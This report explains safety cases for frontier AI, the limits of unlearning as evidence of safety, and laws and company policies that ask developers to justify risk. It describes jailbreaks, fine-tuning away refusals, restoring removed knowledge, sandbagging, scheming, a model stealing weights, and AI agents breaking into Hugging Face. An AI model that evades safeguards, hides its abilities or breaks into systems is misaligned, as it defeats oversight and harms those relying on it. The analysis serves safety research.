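# Safety Cases for Frontier AI and the Role of Unlearning Dangerous Capabilities

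## What a safety case is and what unlearning is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. Since 2024, researchers, governments and companies have been working out how to write them for frontier AI, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones now in use. They worry about severe harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network.

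Unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills and keeps the rest. If a model no longer has the knowledge that a weapon-maker would want, the developer can cite this in a safety case as a reason to think the model is safe. Whether this argument works depends on what a safety case has to establish and on what unlearning does to a model.

### What a safety case contains

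According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry was the first to formally adopt safety cases, in 1965. Operators in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that a plant was safe by following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because an operator could follow the rules without working out how its plant might fail. Safety cases spread as the alternative. Railways, aerospace firms, makers of self-driving cars, hospitals and managers of high-rise buildings now use them, and the UK Ministry of Defence requires one for all the equipment it acquires.

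Much of the writing on AI takes its definition of a safety case from *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

The objectives define what "safe enough" means. In Buhl and colleagues' worked sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Nobody can measure a probability that small by running a model and waiting, which is a large part of why a safety case needs an argument. Buhl and colleagues expect early cases to use cruder objectives, for instance that the model stays below some threshold of dangerous capability.

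The arguments are the claims that together imply the developer has met the objectives, along with the reasons for believing each claim. The evidence is the observable facts that support those claims, such as test results, reports from outside experts and forecasts.

The scope of a safety case matters a good deal for unlearning. It is the set of conditions under which the case holds: what the system is, who can use it and how, for how long, and which changes would require a new case. In the same sketch, the model is available online to anyone with a free account. The developer allows for a year of improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and for some further training. Once users or developers exceed that allowance, the case lapses and the developer must write another.

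A safety case therefore requires more than a test report or a checklist. Suppose a model answers 30 per cent of the questions in a virology exam correctly. A test report only has to give that score. In a safety case, the developer also has to explain why 30 per cent is low enough, why the exam is a fair stand-in for the work an attacker would need done, and why the testers could not have got a better score with more effort. A checklist records that the developer followed good practice, but a developer can do that and still release something dangerous. A safety case has to support a claim about outcomes, and it starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

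Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, complain that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. In older industries, work on the case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service, whereas AI researchers mostly write about whether to release a finished model. The criticism is fair to much of the literature, but less so to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend sketching the argument during development and using the sketch to choose safeguards, including what to leave out of the training data.

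### A small claim tree and two ways to draw it

The argument in a safety case has the shape of a tree, with a broad claim at the top and narrower claims below it. The evidence that Buhl and colleagues list in their sketch is enough to build a small one about biological weapons:

- Top claim: the model, as offered on the developer's website, does not pose an unacceptable risk of enabling a mass-casualty biological attack.
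  - Claim A: an attacker could get serious help from the model only through one of the tasks on a given list. The evidence is a study of possible risks and a consultation with experts.
  - Claim B: the model cannot do any task on the list. The evidence is a set of capability tests and a report from a red team, a group whose job is to make the model do what it should not.
  - Claim C: the model will still be unable to do those tasks a year from now. The evidence is a forecast of how far better prompting and tools will raise its performance.

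The top claim depends on all three supporting claims. If a biologist notices a dangerous task that the list leaves out, Claim A fails, and even excellent test results under Claim B no longer support the top claim. Safety engineers call such a reason for doubt a defeater.

Two notations for these trees are common. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), each claim is a "goal" in a rectangle, and a parallelogram between a goal and its subgoals holds the "strategy" for breaking the goal down. In the tree above, the strategy under the top claim might be "consider every task for which an attacker would need the model". The reader can then judge whether that is a sensible way to divide the problem, separately from whether each subgoal is true.

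Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) puts more emphasis than GSN on each individual link between a claim and its support. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines an argument in CAE as a rule that connects what the author knows or assumes to the claim. Under Claim B, the rule might be that if specialists with ample time and tools cannot get the model to do these tasks, then the model is unable to do them. That is a substantial assumption, and CAE requires the author to write it down, so critics can challenge it. In GSN, "argument" usually means the whole hierarchy of claims rather than a single rule.

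A safety case diagram can leave out the reasoning. Feakins and colleagues point to a published CAE tree for an AI system in which the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats both notations as standard methods but is unsure how much formal structure suits AI, since most of the crucial details will rest on scientific debate about experiments. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, its researchers Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write that nobody can yet produce full and correct safety cases for frontier AI, because nobody yet knows how to make robust arguments that such systems are safe.

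### Four families of argument

The usual classification of possible arguments comes from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which sorts them into four families. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. In a control argument, which includes arguments from safeguards, the developer claims that the measures around the model prevent it from causing a catastrophe. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could do great harm but claims that it reliably behaves as its developers intend. A deference argument relies on the judgment of other AI systems, which have to be at least as credible as human judges. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the families in that order as models become more powerful.

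Inability is the simplest of these to argue, and Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on it. They also expected it to stop working once models became capable enough, which has begun to happen in biology. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with more than 100 experts, records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Much of the interest in unlearning comes from this problem. If a developer could remove the dangerous capability from an otherwise strong model, it might be able to argue inability again.

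### Dual-use capabilities

Most of these capabilities are dual-use, meaning that the same ability can serve legitimate work or serious harm. In biology, an account of the weak points in a country's outbreak response plans helps the officials who have to fix them, but it would also help someone who wanted to start an outbreak. In computer security, penetration testers attack a network with its owner's permission to find flaws before criminals do. A model that is good at this is also good at breaking into networks without permission.

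Removing dangerous knowledge from a model therefore also makes it less useful for legitimate work. For example, a model without detailed knowledge of virology is less useful to a vaccine laboratory as well as to a weapon-maker. The developer has to decide where the dangerous part of a subject begins, even though the same paragraph may be harmless in one context and harmful in another.

### Weights, training and unlearning

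A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of many simple computing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. A user who downloads a model gets these weights and the program that runs them.

The weights get their values in training. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In fine-tuning, the developer then trains the model on additional data, usually far less of it, to adapt the model to a purpose such as reading X-rays or answering questions politely.

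What a neural network learns from a virology textbook is spread across many weights, and those same weights also hold what it learned from other material. Deleting the textbook from the developer's files after training doesn't change the model. Training a new model without the textbook would solve the problem, but a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Unlearning is cheaper. The developer adjusts the finished model's weights so that it performs worse on the chosen material and about as well as before on everything else.

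Unlearning began as a way to protect privacy. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes early work as mostly concerned with small, specialised models and often a response to rules such as the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's data protection law. When a person asks a company to delete her records, the company must also remove their influence from any model it trained on them. The target in such cases is a definite set of data, so the natural standard of success is a model that behaves as though it had never been trained on those records.

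Unlearning for safety, by contrast, aims to remove a capability, which no single set of documents contains. A developer could erase all influence of a hundred dangerous papers and still have a model that works out their contents from ordinary textbooks. That result would fully meet the privacy standard, since a model that never saw the papers could have done the same, but it would be a failure for a safety case because an attacker could still get the answer. A proof that particular data left no trace is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it may sound.

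### Refusing and not knowing

Developers commonly try to keep dangerous knowledge from users by training the model to refuse harmful requests. They reward refusals during fine-tuning and train the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them. This changes how the model responds to requests but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in the weights.

Attackers can still extract that knowledge. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, for example by rephrasing the request, putting it in a cipher or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. Bengio and colleagues cite one effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks, from volunteers and other participants, on leading models. An attacker who is able to fine-tune the model can also remove its refusals that way.

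Unlearning aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that a jailbreak cannot elicit it. But a model that lacks the knowledge can look the same from outside as one that refuses to share it, because neither gives a useful answer. A method sold as unlearning may have produced little more than a deeper kind of refusal, so a developer who wants to claim the knowledge is gone needs more evidence than a list of unhelpful answers. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe unlearning as training meant to "actively suppress" harmful capabilities, which leaves open whether the knowledge is still there. They also warn that current algorithms can be fragile and can damage other abilities.

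### Three kinds of access

How much the difference matters depends on what users can do with the model. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models published with all their data and code. Three broader categories are enough for judging a claim of unlearning.

| Kind of access | What a user can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
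| Hosted without fine-tuning | Send requests through an app or through an API, a channel that lets other software use the model | Filter requests and answers, watch for misuse, close accounts, replace the model |
| Hosted with fine-tuning | All of the above, and train a version of the model on data of the user's choice | All of the above, and inspect the training data and the resulting version |
| Open weights | Download the weights, then run, study, modify and retrain the model on any machine | Publish a better version, with no power over copies already downloaded |

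When a model is hosted and users can't fine-tune it, the weights stay on the developer's servers and an attacker can only send prompts. Refusals and filters are useful here even if imperfect, and unlearning adds another obstacle. If the developer also offers fine-tuning, an attacker can change the weights, but the developer runs the training and can inspect the data.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4. An attacker can then delete the filters, train away the refusals and try to train the missing knowledge back in, all without being monitored. The release also cannot be undone. Strong models are released this way too. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Unlearning is most attractive for open-weight models because most other protections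 are gone, but it also faces the strongest attacks there.

### From removal to safety

Suppose a developer shows that it has unlearned a dangerous capability. What may it conclude about safety?

In an early assessment, Clymer and colleagues classified unlearning as a form of control. The developer erases dangerous facts, keeps checking whether the model has learned them again, and erases them again if it has. They rated such an argument as moderately strong at best, because many ways of causing a catastrophe depend on general skills such as persuasion, which a developer may be unable to remove without damaging the model's reasoning. They concluded that the developer must combine unlearning with other arguments.

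Their answer leaves much open. In that passage they worried mainly about an AI system that evades its developer's control, and such a system might not need any particular fact. Removing a specialised piece of knowledge from the model could matter more against a human attacker who lacks it. They also assume that the developer keeps hold of the model and can go on checking it, which is impossible once the weights are public.

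In the small tree above, successful unlearning would support Claim B, that the model cannot do the tasks on the list. The developer still has to defend the list and show that its tests would have found any capability that survived, that an attacker with the access available to them cannot train the capability back in, and that the attacker cannot supply the missing knowledge by giving the model a few documents. If the model is hosted, the developer has to defend these claims while the safety case is in force, and can withdraw the model if one of them fails. If the weights are open, it has to defend them against anyone who downloads a copy, for as long as copies exist.

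## What laws and company policies ask developers to show

No law in the European Union or the United States requires the developer of a frontier model to submit a full safety case and wait for a regulator to accept it. The EU comes closest, because a developer that follows its code of practice must explain in writing why a model's risks are acceptable. American states mostly require developers to publish their safety procedures and test results. Some companies have voluntarily promised to write safety cases, but their own staff decide whether those cases are good enough.

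### Arguing and disclosing

A disclosure and a safety case can draw on the same tests. If the law requires disclosure, a developer that has applied unlearning to a model complies by publishing the method and accurate test scores from before and after. Readers can then interpret the results themselves. In a safety case, the developer would also have to defend the conclusion it draws from the scores.

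Who judges the explanation also matters. A nuclear regulator who finds a gap in an operator's safety case can keep the plant shut, whereas an AI company can write a thorough argument, approve it internally and release the model without waiting for a regulator.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, give the main reason for starting with disclosure: AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while delay leaves the public exposed to serious risks. A disclosure law at least produces evidence that lawmakers can use later. Also, if nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model, as AISI's researchers believe, a law that required one might produce many weak documents that are safety cases only in name. The drawback of disclosure is that each company still decides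 for itself how much risk is too much.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes one way to meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way.

A company that signs must send the European Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts the model on the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with the Code and Californian law, gives an idea of what the report contains. OpenAI documents a justification for considering the model's systemic risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This has the main parts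 of a safety case: a conclusion about risk, reasons for it and a scope. For an unlearned model, one of the conditions might be that researchers find a way to restore the removed knowledge with little training.

The Code also sets rules for how companies argue from test results to a conclusion. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reproduces the relevant passage. Companies must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's present level. A company can then argue that its model is below a certain tier and that models below that tier pose an acceptable risk, but it needs to support both claims.

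OpenAI commits to revising a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk, such as further training, a new use of the model or a serious incident. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether an update is due. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code's own test. The exemption for unchanged capabilities works poorly for unlearning, because a claim of removal can be proved wrong without any change to the model if an outsider finds a better way to extract what the developer thought was gone. The general duty to revise would cover that discovery if OpenAI learns of it.

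Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It does not approve models in advance, so a company can release a model before any official has assessed its Model Report. If the weights are open, a later order to withdraw the model will not remove copies people have already downloaded.

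### American states

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places most of its duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. As quoted by METR, the statute requires the framework to cover the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results.

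None of this requires the developer to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. But the statute requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, which gives its promises some legal force. A company that promises in its framework to prepare a safety case before each release breaks the law if it leaves one out. This also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

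Singer and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. A year after California passed the law, *Trust but Verify* still treats some basic choices as open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

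How much the law reveals about unlearning will depend on how much detail developers must give. On a lenient reading, a developer could write only that it removes dangerous capabilities "where appropriate". On a stricter reading, the developer would have to name its tests, say what score counts as removal and explain how hard its testers try to recover the knowledge. Only the stricter reading would give an outside expert something to check. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", since a state can't verify a claim about a model's capabilities unless someone independent can test them.

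New York and Illinois have followed California's model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets up an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An audit can be a real check, depending on what the auditor has to assess. An auditor can confirm that a company ran every test in its framework without judging whether those tests could detect a model's hidden knowledge of virology.

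### What OpenAI has promised

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from frontier models. METR, which first proposed such policies in 2023, found that all twelve described protections for deployed models and nine set capability thresholds. Only seven included a commitment to elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model can give. The omission is serious for unlearning, because without thorough elicitation developers can't tell whether a model lacks some knowledge or merely fails to show it. Several companies have revised their policies since.

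Under most of the policies, the company describes a dangerous ability, tests for it, and adds protections when a model has the ability or comes close. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open up new routes. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with a High capability, and while it is still developing a model with a Critical capability.

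OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 applies parts of this approach to the company's legal duties. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its wider practice (OpenAI, 2026). The newer framework sorts chemical and biological capabilities into three tiers. A model reaches the second tier if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A developer that had used unlearning to remove the relevant biology from its model would presumably want to argue that the model had dropped back to the first tier.

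Under OpenAI's rules for interpreting test results, a poor exam score after unlearning would not be enough to move a model down a tier. The company treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting and tools may bring out more later. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI bases the decision on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, informed by its internal Safety Advisory Group and, "as available and appropriate", by outside experts.

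OpenAI has gone further in a separate set of guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026. They followed an incident in July in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The guidelines concern reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. OpenAI now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

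Several senior managers, including the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, each of them should be able to veto the run, and the managers responsible for the training should be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists further elements, including audits, an account of the remaining risks and a "pre-mortem" in which staff record their dissent before anything has gone wrong. He would welcome all of them but doubts that they would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Much of what he lists, such as reviewing datasets and monitoring the model, is closer to a checklist than to an argument.

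The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover neither internal nor external deployment. They deal with models that misbehave during training, so they don't cover a claim that the public can't extract weapons knowledge from the finished model.

By 18 November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release to outside customers. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

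ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will also examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from within the company. OpenAI links the arrangement to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a finding, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. This first round focuses on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so it will contribute little to a claim that biological knowledge is gone from a public model.

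### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic have promised

Google DeepMind appears to have made the firmest commitment to safety cases before release. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, centres on "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. According to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the company may not deploy a model broadly until a designated internal body has approved a documented safety case. Earlier versions applied this review to models that had reached a critical level. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the previous version also called for an explicit decision on whether a model's risks are acceptable. Under Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, the company involves outside parties "where required or appropriate", which allows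 it to make the judgment internally.

Version 3.1 also raised the security standard for misuse risk. The new standard adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to frontierrisk in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Such security supports any safety argument about a hosted model, including one that relies on unlearning, because a thief who copies the weights can retrain them in private, and the developer's assumptions about what an attacker can do with the model no longer hold.

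Anthropic once used language close to that of safety engineering. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes its earlier promise to make an "affirmative case" that it had identified the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, the main document is a risk report, which the company publishes every three to six months. In these reports, such as that of August 2026, Anthropic explains how its models' capabilities, the threats they might pose and the protections around them fit together, and assesses the overall risk. Each report is therefore an argument, but Anthropic need not finish a new one before each release.

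The company also publishes safety goals, and one of them suggests that it relies on filters in biology. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in the filters that guard against chemical and biological weapons. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. Anthropic made the comparison itself. Results like these support a safeguard argument, in which the model may well have the dangerous knowledge but the filters keep it from users.

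### Recommendations in the United Kingdom

Britain has no law requiring any of these documents for frontier models. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, from September 2026, notes that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block them. Developers work with AISI voluntarily. A backbencher's bill on superintelligence is before Parliament, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, but such bills seldom become law.

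The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommends an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament in its report *Guardrails for Growth*, published on 18 November 2026. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that developers set different safety thresholds and that each judges whether its own systems meet them. SCL, a British association for technology law, has summarised the report.

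Two of the ten weaknesses the committee lists are directly relevant to claims of unlearning. It objects that developers can deploy a high-risk system without an independently scrutinised safety assessment, and that safeguards for irreversible model releases are inadequate. Under its proposals, developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A new regulator, separate from AISI, could require independent verification, pause dangerous training, and delay or prohibit deployment.

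Of the measures discussed here, this one would come closest to a compulsory safety case. The developer would have to prove its claim to a regulator with the power to refuse, and a material change in the system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. For an open-weight model, however, the regulator would have to use that power before release. This is still a recommendation, and the government can decline it.

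| Instrument | What the developer produces | When | Who reviews it | Argument or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Law and codes** | | | | |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, under the binding AI Act) | Model Report that justifies accepting the risk | Before the model goes on the market; updates afterwards | The Commission's AI Office, without prior approval | Argument |
| California, SB 53 | Public framework and transparency report | Framework on a standing basis; report by the time of release | State authorities, without prior approval | Disclosure |
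| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Public framework on the Californian model | Standing duty | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Disclosure |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework on the Californian model, with audits | Audits from 2028 | Auditors | Disclosure with a check |
| **Company policies** | | | | |
| OpenAI, training guidelines | Structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case | Before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues | Senior managers, each with a veto | Argument, as an aspiration |
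| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Model Report with a documented justification | Before deployment; six-monthly check for the most capable models | Safety Advisory Group; outside experts where appropriate | Argument |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 | Documented safety case | Before broad deployment | Internal governance body | Argument |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v3 | Public risk report | Every three to six months | Anthropic; outside reviewers in some circumstances | Argument |
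| **Recommendation only** | | | | |
| UK Commons committee, *Guardrails for Growth* | Substantiated safety claims, open to independent testing | Before deployment and after material changes | Proposed new regulator, with power to prohibit deployment | Argument |

### Unlearning, data filtering and numerical limits

None of the laws or codes in the table names unlearning as an acceptable way to reduce risk. SB 53 lets the developer choose the technique. The EU Code's list of example mitigations begins with filtering and cleaning the training data and doesn't include unlearning, although the Code allows new methods. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions neither unlearning nor filtering the training data. Its September guidelines do recommend cleaning datasets, but according to The Indian Express, this is to avoid rewarding a model for cheating at its tasks, not to find hazardous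 biology.

A developer may still use unlearning under any of these rules, but it has to show that the method worked. The EU Code sets the most demanding standard. It requires mitigations to be robust under adversarial pressure, and gives jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks as examples. Companies must also consider how they will release the model. Unlearning that resists adversarial prompts but can be reversed by an hour of retraining might therefore meet the standard for a hosted model without fine-tuning, but not for the same model with open weights.

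None of these laws or policies sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe either. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI uses a similar definition. Both definitions set a threshold only for severity, whereas the objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch also sets a maximum probability. OpenAI estimates both the probability and the severity of chemical, biological and cyber harm, but its framework gives no figure above which it would refuse to release a model.

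Some companies set numerical limits on test scores instead. METR singles out xAI and Magic for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Such a limit is easy to check, but a developer still has to explain why a model that scores below it is safe. The Commons committee lists the lack of defined risk thresholds among the ten weaknesses it identifies. It thinks ministers should decide how much risk society accepts, with technical evidence from AISI.

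OpenAI's leaders have since proposed common thresholds for the whole industry. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to prove their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a threshold. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this. OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity figures and that the measure does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

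Perplexity is also limited as a measure of unlearning. A developer that removes a narrow part of virology from a model tries to preserve its performance on all other text, so its overall perplexity should hardly change. A threshold that relied on perplexity alone would put the model in the same class before and after the removal. To get credit for the unlearning, the developer would need to test the dangerous capability separately.

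## How developers argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability

Clymer and colleagues break the inability argument, which holds that a model could not cause the harm even without restrictions, into six premises:

1. A red team has identified the strategies that users, or the AI system itself, could follow to cause an unacceptable outcome if the model were unrestricted.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe tests chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
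3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning meant to make it pass.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has at those tasks.
5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good as real adversaries at finding harmful strategies.

The argument fails if any one of these premises is false. A test score is direct evidence only of whether the model fails the tasks. To support the other premises, the developer needs research on threats, experiments on the tests themselves, and forecasts.

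### From harmful strategies to proxy tasks

A red team starts from an outcome, such as a biological attack, and works back to the ways a model could contribute. In one of Clymer and colleagues' examples, a terrorist asks a chatbot for detailed instructions. In another, an AI system breaks into its developer's servers to steal the weights of a more powerful model. Developers can support such a list with earlier research and advice from specialists, but the list is inadequate if it omits even one plausible strategy.

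Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One supporting claim was that a scheming model would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) looked for disasters that had needed no stealth and found two clear ones. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after deploying bad code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes. Each time, a single change went out through a privileged channel and ordinary checks failed to stop it. Both were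 accidents, so they don't prove that a model could cause such a disaster on purpose, but they undermine the claim that severe harm requires great stealth.

Once the red team has its list, it needs proxy tasks that it can test safely, since it can't ask a model to help build a biological weapon and wait to see if the weapon works. Clymer and colleagues suggest, for example, testing whether the model can correctly answer more than half the questions in a dataset related to bioweapon development. A model that fails the proxy must also be unable to do the dangerous task, though a model that passes may be unable to do it too. A good proxy is therefore either easier than the dangerous task or a step that no attacker can skip. If an attacker could look up the facts covered by the questions and use the model only for help in the laboratory, a low score would be weak evidence that the model lacks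 the dangerous capability.

It is hard to establish how well a proxy matches the real danger. Barrett and colleagues found that the Gemini tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use. They reached much the same conclusions about its situational awareness.

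Unlearning makes it even harder to infer from a test score whether a model has a dangerous capability. A virology exam is a reasonable proxy for an ordinary model's practical skills partly because a model that has learned the exam material has probably learned much of the surrounding subject too. Training the model specifically to lose the exam material breaks that connection. The score falls, but the model may still have the practical skills.

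### Failure after fine-tuning

Showing that a model lacks a capability is harder than showing that it has one, which takes only one good demonstration. A model may fail a test because the testers used poor prompts, or an advanced model might be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it can. To address this, Clymer and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model on the proxy tasks. For example, members of the red team might do the tasks themselves and train the model on records of their work. If the model still fails, the developer has much better evidence of inability.

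OpenAI tried this in 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero. They then trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser. The training data included the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark of weapons-related knowledge.

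The fine-tuned gpt-oss model beat the expert baseline on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, but fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. The two models were about equal on average on outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity even after fine-tuning.

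That evidence is close to an inability argument for an open-weight model. It is far better than the refusal rates that developers had reported for other open-weight releases, since anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing.

The developer still has to show that the fine-tuning brought out the model's full capability. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues called supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate successful examples, the "gold standard". They considered reinforcement learning weaker evidence of inability, because it can only strengthen good behaviour that the model happens to try. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning. When they tried supervised fine-tuning in cybersecurity, using successful transcripts from an internal precursor of o3, performance did not improve. gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning before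 release, so the 2024 ranking may not apply to models like it.

If training does not raise a model's scores, the model may have no further capability to reveal, or the training may have been inadequate. Clymer and colleagues list several ways the training could fall short. The examples may be too few or too similar, or they may demonstrate one way of doing a task when the model can only do it another way. The training process may also go wrong, or a sufficiently advanced system might resist it.

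Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their software tools basic. They also did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training data, and they accept that doing so might have raised the scores. This is probably the most important attack to try before claiming that a capability is gone, because someone with a downloaded copy of the model could collect similar documents and train on them.

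### Lasting inability and real adversaries

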